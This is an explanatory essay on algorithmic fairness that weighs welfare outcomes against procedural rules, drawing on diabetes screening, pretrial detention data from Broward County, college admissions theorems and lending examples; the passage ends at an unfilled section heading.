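# Judging algorithms by welfare outcomes or by fair procedures

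## What is the difference between a fair procedure and a good outcome?

A decision algorithm is a procedure, usually a statistical model with a cut-off, that turns facts about a person into a decision or recommendation. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, clinics to decide whom to test for a disease, and courts to help judges decide which defendants to release before trial. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study when these decisions are fair, and most of their answers are rules, such as requiring the algorithm to ignore race or to make mistakes equally often in each racial group. Consequentialist critics argue that such rules can hurt the people they are meant to protect, and that algorithms should be judged by their effects on people's lives. Defenders of fair procedure reply that some ways of treating people are wrong regardless of the results, and that estimates of who will be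 better off are easy to get wrong or abuse.

### One screening decision

Screening for diabetes illustrates most of the vocabulary. About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes, and early diagnosis lets patients change their diet and exercise before the disease damages the heart, kidneys or eyes. Testing also has drawbacks, such as the expense and time off work, so people who almost certainly do not have the disease are better off without it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate from earlier medical research that patients typically benefit from screening when their risk of diabetes is above 1.5%.

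To apply that advice, a clinic uses a model to estimate the probability that each patient has diabetes. The model's inputs, called *features*, are recorded facts about the patient, here age, body mass index and perhaps race. Race is a *protected attribute*, a trait that law or morality treats as a suspect basis for decisions. The model's estimate is called a *risk score*, and the clinic offers a test to everyone whose score is above the *decision threshold* of 1.5%.

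Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have diabetes. The *base rate*, the share of a group with the outcome, is 10%. The clinic screens 400 people, 95 of whom have the disease. The *false negative rate*, the share of people with diabetes whom the clinic doesn't screen, is 5 out of 100, or 5%. The *false positive rate*, the share of people without diabetes whom it does screen, is 305 out of 900, or about 34%. Much of the fairness literature consists of comparing these rates between men and women or across racial groups.

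*Calibration* is a property of the scores themselves. Scores are calibrated if, in every group and at every score, the share of patients who turn out to have diabetes roughly matches the risk they were given. Among patients given a risk of 2%, for example, about two in a hundred should have it. Some definitions are weaker. In the loan example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), calibration requires only that white and black applicants with the same 10% estimate default at similar rates, whether or not that rate is 10%. Even under the stricter definition, calibrated scores can be crude. A bank that looked only at neighbourhoods, and ignored income and credit history, could produce calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people who live in high-risk areas.

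### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold like 1.5% follows from a short piece of decision theory. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) sets it out for judges who must detain or release defendants awaiting trial, and the same reasoning applies to screening. Suppose that acting on someone who really has the outcome is worth 1, because it finds a case of diabetes or prevents a violent crime. Suppose also that acting on anyone imposes the same burden c, a number between 0 and 1 in the same units. If a person's risk is p, the expected benefit of acting is p, so its expected net value is p − c, while doing nothing is worth 0. The decision-maker therefore does better by acting exactly when p is greater than c.

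The argument carries over to a whole population. Let d(X) be 1 for people with features X on whom the policy acts and 0 for the rest, and let p(X) be their risk. The average value of the policy is then

E[d(X) · (p(X) − c)],

which adds up p − c over everyone the policy acts on and averages over the population. Each person contributes a separate term, so the best policy takes every positive term and leaves out every negative one. That amounts to one threshold, c, for everybody. Group membership does not appear in the formula, although it can still matter through p if race helps to predict the disease. Read this way, a 1.5% threshold means that one screening costs 1.5% of what it is worth to find a case, or that about 67 screenings are an acceptable price for one diagnosis.

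This depends on several assumptions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat all violent crimes as equally harmful, and detention as equally harmful to each defendant, though they say that relaxing either assumption would not change the formal results much. They call the quantity "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term and systemic effects. The derivation also sets no limit on how many people the decision-maker may act on. That fits diabetes testing, which a health system could in principle offer to every adult, better than college admissions, where admitting one applicant means rejecting another. In the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues build their analysis around this contrast, because people who agree about whom to screen may still disagree about how a college should weigh academic preparation against diversity.

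The single threshold is a kind of fair procedure because it holds everyone to the same standard. Someone could defend it on that ground without mentioning utility.

### Three families of fairness rule

Common fairness rules require something else. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues sort them into three families: blinding, equal decision rates and equal error rates.

*Blinding* means withholding a protected attribute, and sometimes its close stand-ins, from the model or person making the decision. For example, if the only inputs are age and body mass index, two patients who match on both must get the same decision, whatever their race. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness", and legal scholars call it "anti-classification".

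A rule of *equal decision rates* requires the clinic to screen the same share of each group, no matter how common diabetes is in each. Its usual technical names are demographic parity and statistical parity.

*Equal error rates* means that among people with the same true condition, errors are equally common in every group. Among patients who have diabetes, for example, the share who miss out on a test must be the same in every group. The rule can apply to false negatives, false positives, or both. When it applies to both, it is called "equalized odds".

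A *parity rule* requires a decision rate or an error rate to be equal across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that when detention rates or false positive rates must be equal, the best policy still uses risk thresholds, but generally a different one for each group. A court might have to detain black defendants whose risk is above 20% and white defendants whose risk is above 10%. Using different thresholds instead of a common one makes the overall outcome worse, and some of the harm can fall on the disadvantaged group.

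A decision-maker also cannot simply adopt every attractive criterion of fairness, because some can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the field to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending and does not use race as an input. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants high risk far more often than white ones. The tool's defenders could answer that a black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements were true. Two teams of computer scientists then proved that, when reoffending rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can have equal error rates across the groups and also give scores that imply the same likelihood of reoffending in each. Choosing between the criteria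 therefore requires some view of what fairness is for.

### Constraints, consequences and Rawls's three cases

*Consequentialism* is the view that only outcomes, assessed impartially, matter morally. According to *act consequentialism*, the best action in any situation is the one with the best consequences. According to *rule consequentialism*, people should follow the set of rules that will lead to the best consequences overall.

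Unlike consequentialist theories, deontological theories constrain action by forbidding or requiring some acts whatever their consequences. Some religious traditions, for instance, restrict lending money. A consequentialist ranks all the available policies by their results and chooses the best, while a deontologist first rules out any that violate a constraint.

We cannot tell which of these views someone holds just from their support for a fairness rule. As Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out, people can treat a fairness constraint as an end in itself or as a rule of thumb that tends to produce equitable results. Two officials might both insist on race-blind diabetes scores, one because he believes judging patients by race is inherently wrong, the other because she believes race-based medicine encourages damaging beliefs about inherent differences. Good evidence that blinding leaves patients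 sicker on balance, even after counting its effects on those beliefs, would give the second official a reason to drop the rule but would not weaken the first official's reason for keeping it.

The philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), based on whether we can say what a just result would be without mentioning the procedure. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, summarises this distinction.

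- In *perfect procedural justice* we can, and some procedure guarantees that result. If one person cuts a cake and the other chooses, each gets at least half by their own estimate.
- In *imperfect procedural justice* we know what the right result would be, but no procedure always reaches it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and any set of rules will sometimes fail.
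- In *pure procedural justice* no result is just in itself. Whoever wins a properly run lottery has won fairly, and the procedure is what makes the result just.

Screening for diabetes is most like the trial. There is a fact about who has the disease, no model always detects it, and a clinic that learns of a better procedure has a reason to switch. Some allocations are closer to the lottery, such as the US Diversity Visa, which gives an equal chance to everyone who meets minimal criteria. Lending is harder to classify because, although there is a fact about whether an applicant would repay, it is not obvious that the just result is to lend to exactly those who would. Rawls's cases also leave room for the view that some results are better than others, but certain ways of pursuing the better ones are still impermissible. This view is important to the defence of blinding. Courts act on a similar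 view when they exclude a coerced confession even if it is true.

### Card and Smith's critique

In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) apply the philosophical distinction to the rules of machine learning and offer what they describe as the first explicitly consequentialist critique of those rules. Their running example is a loan. A relative who is asked for money, a bank executive who writes a lending policy and a legislator who regulates banks all face versions of the same problem, with effects that spread further at each level. They observe that fairness research has worked almost entirely at the level of the bank and largely ignored the wider context.

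Card and Smith divide fairness criteria by what one needs to check them. Blinding, the rule that similar people must receive similar predictions, and lotteries among qualified applicants can all be checked by inspecting the policy, without data on results. Card and Smith see these as restrictions, set in advance, on which policies are acceptable. Such rules are defined without reference to their effects and include no way of finding out what those effects are, which gives them "more of a deontological flavor". The people who proposed these rules may have expected good results, but Card and Smith think it is far from obvious that good results follow.

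Parity rules look more promising to a consequentialist, because checking them requires data on real decisions. For error rates these data are hard to get, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Card and Smith argue that parity rules, which they take to include equal calibration, are still a severely restricted form of consequentialism. The rules cover only the people the algorithm decides about, and leave out families, neighbours and everyone else the decisions affect. They also cover only immediate effects. Consequentialists sometimes multiply the value of what happens t steps into the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A parity rule in effect sets γ to 0, which gives no weight to anything after the first step. Using such a rule also presupposes that only a single statistic, such as the approval rate or the false negative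 rate, has moral value.

A lender's approval rates don't measure whether its loans help or harm borrowers. Equal approval rates might widen access to credit for people whom banks have long shut out, and a loan that pays for an education or starts a business can greatly improve a borrower's life. But easier credit can also lead to speculative borrowing and financial ruin, as it did for many in the American subprime mortgage crisis.

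Card and Smith's argument shows that satisfying a fairness metric does not guarantee a good result, but not that any particular rule makes anyone worse off. That would take a model or evidence about the rule in question, and they say they are not predicting disaster from any particular constraint. Their verdict that existing proposals are "fatally flawed" is stronger than this supports, at least for a reader who is not already a consequentialist. Someone who bars the use of race because it is wrong to judge people by race believes that the effects do not decide the matter, so not measuring them is no oversight. Card and Smith partly concede this. They do not claim that consequentialism is correct, and they discuss its problems at length: nobody can predict distant effects well, and there is no universally acceptable way to value outcomes, so choosing one is "fundamentally a political act".

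The same critique applies to the threshold derivation. "Immediate utility" excludes long-run effects by definition, and it reduces everything of value to a benefit of 1 and a cost of c. In lending, it also matters whose benefit and cost these are, because if they are the bank's, the threshold maximises profit. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, raises this objection to the field as a whole. He argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the interests of the decision-maker, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

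### Two confusing labels

The technical literature uses "outcome" and "consequentialist" in a different sense. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini et al., 2022) places equal error rates within "consequential modeling", on the ground that an error is a consequence. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) classes demographic parity as distributive or "outcome" fairness, and keeps "procedural fairness" for models that reason in the same way about similar people from different groups. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, classes demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration as "outcome fairness". Yet *Learning to be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood et al., 2021) calls the dominant approach to fair machine learning "deontological". The meaning of "procedural"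 is also disputed. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports Xiang and Raji's objection that the machine-learning sense is too narrow legally, because procedural justice concerns the whole system around an algorithm, including the laws that govern it and how people use it.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an outcome. An algorithm produces an approval, a score or an error for a person, while *welfare* is how well that person's life then goes. "Good outcome" is clearest when used only for welfare. A *consequentialist critique* of a rule is then the objection that another available rule would have better results for people. A *procedural critique* is an objection to how a decision is made, such as which facts it uses, whatever its results. By these definitions, a parity rule is not consequentialist merely because checking it requires counting decisions.

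A person can reject a parity rule without being a consequentialist. Several philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reject equal error rates, or give them less weight, on grounds of fairness, and their arguments don't depend on any claim about whose life goes better. Brian Hedden argues that calibration within each group is the only proposed statistical criterion that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Benjamin Eva wants each group's average score to match its base rate. Deborah Hellman treats a gap between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as only a sign that something may be unfair, since the ratio also depends on base rates.

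## How can equal decision rates or equal error rates leave a disadvantaged group worse off?

Groups usually differ in how risk varies among their members, so parity rules generally require a different threshold for each group. The decision-maker then has to act on some people it would do better to leave alone, and pass over others when acting would be better. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does in practice.

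### Infra-marginality

Suppose a clinic knows each patient's true risk of diabetes and screens everyone whose risk is above 1.5%. It serves three groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, 500 patients have a risk of 1% and 500 have a risk of 5%. In group B, 200 have a risk of 1% and 800 have a risk of 5%. In group C, everyone has a risk of 3%.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3% | 4.2% | 3% |
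| Screening rate | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| False negative rate | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 49% | 79% | 100% |

The clinic treats people with the same risk identically, yet its screening and error rates differ between the groups. In group A, about 30 people have diabetes, 25 with a 5% risk and 5 with a 1% risk, so the clinic misses 5 of the 30 cases. In group B it misses 2 of 42. Groups A and C have the same base rate but different screening and error rates, because risk varies within group A and not within group C. Corbett-Davies and colleagues made this point in 2017 with two simulated populations of defendants who had the same average risk but different detention and false positive rates.

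Economists call this problem *infra-marginality* and first encountered it when testing for discrimination by human decision-makers. A threshold determines what happens at the margin, to people whose risk is close to the cut-off. Screening rates and error rates also count people far from the margin, so they depend on how many such people each group has. In their 2018 review, Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that a gap in error rates reflects the shapes of the risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. A group with a higher false positive rate may face a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or may just have a higher base rate. Better data would not generally remove the gap unless it made prediction perfect.

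Suppose the clinic must screen groups A and B at the same rate. It could screen 300 of group A's low-risk patients. By the p − c formula, each of those tests is worth 0.01 − 0.015, a loss of 0.005 of the value of a diagnosis, so the total loss is equivalent to 1.5 diagnoses. Or it could turn away 300 of group B's high-risk patients, losing 0.035 each time, or the equivalent of 10.5 diagnoses in total. Only the second option makes group B worse off. Because the clinic can comply with the parity rule in either way, the rule does not by itself determine who loses.

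Real populations have people at nearly every level of risk, though, and then the cheapest way to comply usually hurts people in both groups. The first patients to lose a test are barely above the threshold and lose almost nothing. The first to get an unnecessary test are barely below it and also lose almost nothing. A clinic trying to keep the total loss small will therefore do some of each. If w_g is group g's share of the population and t_g is its threshold, the best policy with equal screening rates satisfies

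Σ w_g (t_g − c) = 0.

Raising the common screening rate slightly adds a few patients from each group, in proportion to the group's size, and those patients have risk t_g. At the best rate, these additions have no net benefit, so the average of the group thresholds, weighted by group size, is c. If one group's threshold is below c, another's must be above it. Requiring equal false negative rates or equal false positive rates gives a similar equation with different weights.

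### Diabetes screening

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues worked through the same problem with real data. They used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which combines interviews with laboratory tests, and took about 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 from the years 2011 to 2018. Their model estimates risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. (Leaving race out would cause a different problem, because the model would then underestimate the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients.)

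About 85% of the sample have an estimated risk above 1.5%. To equalise screening rates without changing the total number of tests, a health system would screen the riskiest 85% of each group.

| Group | Share above the 1.5% threshold | Share screened under equal rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 76% | 85% | 9 points more |
| Black | 88% | 85% | 3 points fewer |
| Hispanic | 90% | 85% | 5 points fewer |
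| Asian | 93% | 85% | 8 points fewer |

This policy uses a threshold of about 1% for White patients and about 2.5% for Asian patients. The additional White patients tested have risks between 1% and 1.5%, so they can expect to be worse off with the test. The Asian patients who miss out have risks between 1.5% and 2.5% and could have expected to benefit. Black and Hispanic patients also lose useful tests, so all three minority groups do worse than they would under the single 1.5% threshold.

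Equalizing false negative rates has a similar effect. Under the 1.5% threshold, the system fails to screen 1.7% of White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who have it. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7%, so the system would miss fewer White patients with diabetes but more Asian patients with it.

Whether the White patients are worse off depends on whether we judge the policy before or after we know who has diabetes. Someone with a 1.2% risk can expect to lose slightly from being tested, so Chohlas-Wood and colleagues count such patients as harmed. But roughly one in 80 of them has diabetes and gains a great deal from the test. The Asian patients are worse off either way, because their prospects are worse beforehand and more of them end up with undiagnosed diabetes.

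Equal screening rates leave some Asian patients clearly worse off, but each loses little. An Asian patient with a 2% risk who misses a test loses 0.02 − 0.015, or 0.005, of the value of a diagnosis. About 80 in every 1,000 Asian patients lose a test this way, and none of them loses much more than 0.01, so the total loss is less than the value of one diagnosis per 1,000 Asian patients. Still, it's hard to see how anyone benefits. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find it difficult to justify equal error rates in diabetes screening by their consequences.

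A health system could also equalise the false negative rates by lowering only the White threshold until it missed the same share of White cases as Asian cases. No Asian patient would lose a test, though many more low-risk White patients would have to take one. Both policies satisfy the parity rule equally well. That is one reason some philosophers object to levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

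### Pretrial detention in Broward County

Mistakes do much more harm when the decision is whether to jail someone. In 2019, Idaho legislators proposed requiring pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but the bill never passed, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note.

The 2017 study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimates the harm such rules would cause, using ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. It counts a defendant as dangerous if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. The researchers trained their own risk model on everything in the records except race. Its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the AUC.

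The researchers then looked for the safest policy that detained 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. With no fairness rule, the safest policy is to detain everyone above a single risk threshold. This policy detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The researchers compared it with the safest policy under each of three parity rules. The third rule, conditional parity, requires equal detention rates only among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions. A detainee counts as low risk if their risk falls below the single threshold.

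| Rule | Low-risk share of detainees | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity | 10% | 4% |

A court that detained 30% of the 3,377 defendants would jail about 1,010 people. Under equal detention rates, about 170 of them would be low-risk people jailed in place of 170 higher-risk people, whom the court would release. The study's error rates and the county's rates of violent rearrest (21% for black defendants and 12% for white ones) imply that roughly 210 of the people released under the single threshold would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. A 9% increase would add about 20 people to that number. So each time the court jails a low-risk person in place of a higher-risk one, it adds, on average, about a one-in-nine chance of a violent crime.

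It is less clear who loses here than in the diabetes example. Replacing detention rates of 40% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants with a common rate of 30% jails fewer black defendants and more white ones, so the low-risk defendants newly detained are white. Black defendants gain as a group. The argument that black people lose depends on who the victims of crime are. In their 2018 review, Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that victims of violent crime usually know the offender, and that most violent crime takes place within racial groups. If so, black communities suffer most of the harm when a court releases high-risk black defendants. This is plausible, but the Broward study did not count victims by race, and someone would have to weigh those crimes against the freedom of the additional black defendants released. The study is good evidence that equalizing detention rates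 causes harm, but weaker evidence that the harm falls on the disadvantaged group.

A court can also equalise error rates by using worse information. The 2018 review pooled low-risk and high-risk black defendants in the Broward data into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in a set its average risk score, which amounts to ignoring facts that distinguish the defendants. With the detention threshold fixed at 25%, the false positive rate for black defendants fell as the scores got worse. It matched the white rate only when the AUC for black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. The court would then be choosing which black defendants to detain largely by chance, instead of detaining the riskiest.

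The 2017 study mentions several ways to reduce wrongful detention without using separate thresholds. Courts could collect better data, detain fewer people of every race, or replace jail with supervision in the community.

### Making a parity rule stricter

Developers rarely require exact parity. They usually allow a gap of up to some tolerance ε and may then try to shrink it, assuming that a smaller gap is fairer to the disadvantaged group. Hu and Chen (2019) tested that assumption in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. They studied a linear support vector machine, a model that draws a straight boundary through people's features and gives everyone on one side the good outcome, such as a loan. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who get the good outcome.

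Hu and Chen then tightened the fairness tolerance ε step by step and tracked what happened to each person. Over some ranges of ε, the model's boundary moves and its own measure of error gets worse, but nobody's result changes. A developer could therefore report a fairer model even though no one in either group had gained. At certain values of ε, someone crosses the boundary in one direction or the other, so a group's welfare can rise and fall repeatedly as the rule gets stricter. On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records, Hu and Chen found that some stricter settings left both men and women worse off than looser ones.

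A fairness rule can leave a disadvantaged group worse off partly because it does not directly control who gets the good outcome. Like many developers, Hu and Chen replaced the gap in decision rates with a measure that is easier to compute, the covariance between people's group and their distance from the decision boundary. Tilting the boundary can reduce that covariance while taking loans away from people in both groups.

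Hu and Chen conclude that always preferring the "fairer" model violates the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everyone is at least as well off under one option as under another, society should rank the first at least as high. They prove that such cases exist, but not how common they are across datasets. Their measure of welfare is also crude, because by that measure both groups would do best if the bank lent to everyone, including people who could not repay, and only the model's own losses count against doing so. Still, the result undermines the habit of reading a smaller gap as a gain for the disadvantaged group.

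### College admissions and Pareto dominance

Stakeholders may disagree about what a good outcome is, especially when places are limited. A policy is *Pareto dominated* if there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder considers at least as good and at least one considers better. It is *strongly* Pareto dominated if every stakeholder strictly prefers the same alternative. If a fairness rule leads to dominated policies, that is a powerful objection to the rule, because it doesn't depend on which stakeholder is right.

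Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, make this objection using a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

u(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] + λ · 1[x is in the target group].

The first term is the probability that the applicant would graduate if admitted. The second is a bonus of λ for applicants from a racial group that is underrepresented in higher education. If λ is ¼, the college values an applicant from that group with a 50% chance of graduating as highly as an applicant from outside it with a 75% chance. Stakeholders can choose any λ of zero or more, so they may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they all prefer the applicant more likely to graduate when comparing two from the same group.

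Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that every efficient policy then admits applicants above some threshold within each group, though the thresholds may differ between groups. These policies make up the *Pareto frontier*, and many fairness rules usually rule out all of them. Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. With two groups, the college has two thresholds to set. The number of places and the first requirement together determine both, so the second requirement can hold only by coincidence.

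The theorem shows that for "almost every" distribution of applicants, this coincidence does not occur, and any policy that obeys the rule is strongly Pareto dominated. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove similar results for several other causal definitions of fairness and for ordinary equalized odds. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants and λ = ¼, the best policy under each causal rule they studied produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some other policy available to the college. Corbett-Davies and colleagues broadened these results in 2023 and concluded that both parity rules and rules that limit the influence of race typically lead to strongly dominated policies.

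There are important exceptions, because a rule with only one requirement can sometimes be met on the frontier. Suppose that admitting the applicants most likely to graduate would give the target group a lower admission rate. A college that instead equalises admission rates, and admits the applicants most likely to graduate within each group, gains diversity but has fewer graduates. A stakeholder who puts enough weight on diversity (a large enough λ) would choose that policy. Similarly, offering free rides to court to equal shares of black and white defendants is one of several defensible ways to divide a fixed budget. Equal rates are harder to defend in diabetes screening, where there is no budget to divide.

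The theorem also does not measure how far a policy falls below the frontier. The term "strongly dominated" covers both a policy that falls short by one graduate and one student from the target group and a policy that admits people at random.

### How counterfactual fairness can require a lottery

*Counterfactual fairness* is meant to remove both the direct and the indirect effects of race. Race can affect admissions even if a college never looks at it, because race influences the schools people attend, and schools influence test scores. The rule requires that, among applicants with any given race and score (X), the share admitted equals the share who would have been admitted if their race had been different and everything that follows from race had changed with it. In symbols, E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X], where D is the decision and D(a′) is the decision the applicant would have received as a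 member of group a′. Some statisticians doubt that "changing someone's race" has a clear enough meaning for this to work.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, in the admissions example, the only policies that satisfy the rule give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score or race.

1. Find the applicants with the best chance of admission. Suppose they belong to group 0 and their chance is 80%.
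2. Imagine these applicants as members of group 1. Their schooling would have been different, so their scores would have been different too, and the model assumes that any score is possible for some of them.
3. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance of admission in this imagined world to be 80% as well. Nobody's chance is above 80%, so the average can be 80% only if every applicant in group 1, at every score, has a chance of exactly 80%.
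4. Now take any other applicant in group 0. If they had belonged to group 1, their chance would have been 80%, so the rule requires their actual chance to be 80%.

Everyone therefore has the same chance. If the college has places for 30% of applicants, the best it can do is give each a 30% chance of admission.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second step. If belonging to group 1 lowered everyone's score by exactly 50 points, the college could satisfy the rule by setting group 1's threshold 50 points lower, which is probably close to what supporters of the rule have in mind. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but think such uniform effects are rare. Adding more information doesn't necessarily help. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age under the rule but still not by test score.

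This is a strong objection to using the formula as a design rule, but a weaker one to the idea behind it, that colleges should not penalise people for disadvantages caused by their race. Someone could accept that idea and conclude that the formula expresses it badly.

### What the results assume

All of these arguments compare a parity rule with decisions based on accurate risk estimates. But courts observe only arrests, not crimes. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, a model trained on arrests may overstate the risk of black defendants, and a single risk threshold would then hold them to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) take this problem seriously but argue that it matters less for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is close to that of the offenders victims report. The diabetes data have less of this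 problem, since everyone in the survey took a blood test. Even where risk estimates are biased, equalising error rates would correct the bias only by luck, because the gap between groups reflects both the bias and any real difference in risk.

The single threshold also assumes that an action does the same harm to everybody. In their 2018 review, Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that detaining black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white defendants, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining black defendants. But parity rules set thresholds by the shape of each group's risk distribution, not by the size of these harms, so there is no reason to expect them to produce the thresholds that the harms would justify.

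The dominance theorems also assume that stakeholders' preferences belong to the same family. A stakeholder who wants to favour poorer applicants falls outside that family because they would rank people within each racial group differently. So does anyone who values parity for its own sake, because the alternative policy lacks parity. For these stakeholders, the theorems show what must be given up to achieve parity, but not that giving it up is a mistake.

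In the theorems, a policy is "feasible" as long as it doesn't admit more people than there are places. But the policies on the frontier generally use different thresholds for different races, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court has barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. An American college may therefore be unable to adopt a policy that beats the fairness rule in the theorems.

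Allowing approximate parity does not rescue the rules in principle. The 2017 study shows that if false positive rates may differ by a fixed amount, the safest policy still uses risk thresholds, and these will generally differ between groups when the limit binds. It does make a large difference to the cost. If f is the density of people near the threshold c, then moving a group's threshold from c to t loses about

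f · (t − c)² / 2

per member of the group, because a larger shift affects more people and also affects people who have more to lose. Halving the shift therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. Raising the threshold for Asian patients to 2% instead of 2.5%, for example, would do roughly a quarter of the harm. A rule that narrows a gap can be cheap even when a rule that closes it is not.

### Can fairness come at little or no cost?

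One response to the theorems is to put efficiency first and fairness second. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) describes a planner who rejects any policy that is Pareto dominated, meaning that another policy is better for both groups, and then chooses the least unfair of those that remain. The planner can use any definition of unfairness, but fairness affects the choice only when the groups' interests conflict. In the diabetes example, this planner would keep the single threshold, since moving away from it lowers the expected welfare of both groups.

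*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) applies a fairness principle to the college's goals instead of its decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues let each stakeholder pick any value for λ, but this paper sets λ at the level where, once the college knows an applicant's test score, learning the applicant's group would not help it pursue its goals. In a simulation, this produced 97 fewer graduates overall but 394 more from the minority group, and so 491 fewer from the majority. The policy stays on the frontier, though people who care only about the number of graduates would still oppose it.

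Choosing a different statistic can also avoid the conflict. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate it would have if the college did not exist. Many policies on the frontier satisfy this standard perfectly. A drawback is that the college must still choose among these efficient policies on other grounds.

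Other researchers argue that the conflict is small in practice. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could help only a limited number of people. When they adjusted each group's cut-off so that the models found people in need at similar rates across groups, the accuracy of the resulting lists hardly changed.

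This doesn't contradict the theorems, which show that there is almost always some loss, but not that it is large. When a programme swaps people near the cut-off, their estimated needs are similar, so the squared term in the formula would predict a small loss. These programmes also hand out a scarce benefit, a setting where one parity requirement can be compatible with an efficient policy. Broward is a harder case because its groups have quite different risk distributions, the rule requires exact parity, and a mistake means jail or a violent crime. Welfare can also fall when accuracy doesn't, because an equally accurate list can direct help to people who benefit less from it.

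How much harm a parity rule does also depends on what it is compared with. The Broward study compares each parity rule with the best policy its model can find, not with judges' actual decisions. Those decisions may be much worse than the best policy, in which case a new tool could reduce both crime and racial gaps even if it had to satisfy a parity rule. A single threshold for everyone would reduce crime further, but a county that can get political support only for the constrained tool may reasonably prefer it to no tool.

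Developers may also be able to choose among several models that are equally accurate on average. Such models often disagree about individuals, and some produce smaller gaps between groups than others. When they do, a developer can choose the model with the smallest gap without losing accuracy, and one who never looked for it has little excuse for the larger gap. This search can remove disparities that come from arbitrary choices in building the model, but not those that come from real differences in risk. In the diabetes survey, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients are above the screening threshold, and a model that put both groups at 85% would have to be wrong about many people's risk.

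## Do fairness statistics show who actually benefits?

The comparisons of diabetes screening and pretrial detention assumed that the benefit and harm of each decision were known. In lending, education and much of medicine, nobody knows in advance how much a decision will help or harm the person it affects, and approval rates and error rates do not measure this.

### Prediction, decision and effect

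Kasy separates the prediction, the decision and the effect with notation from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what. Take a company choosing which employees to promote. It predicts each employee's contribution to profit, M, from recorded facts about them. D is the decision, 1 for promotion and 0 for none. Y is the employee's welfare, which has two possible values, Y¹ with the promotion and Y⁰ without it. The employee's actual welfare is

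Y = D · Y¹ + (1 − D) · Y⁰,

and the effect of promotion on that employee is Y¹ − Y⁰.

In Kasy's example, the company's algorithm passes over two Black employees for promotion. It predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. If the predictions are right, the company is maximising profit, and an economist using the standard definition would say that it has not discriminated. The economist would reach that conclusion by comparing D with M, without considering how much promotion would have improved the lives of the two employees or of the colleagues promoted instead.

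Decision-makers often use risk as a substitute for effect, assuming that people at the highest risk gain the most from help. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume something similar in a simulation of free rides to court. They give each defendant a probability of appearing without a ride and assume that everyone who gets a ride appears. Under that assumption, someone with a 70% risk of missing court gains more from a ride than someone with a 30% risk. But if the first person is avoiding court and the second just has no car, the ride would help the second person more.

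### When more loans lower a group's credit scores

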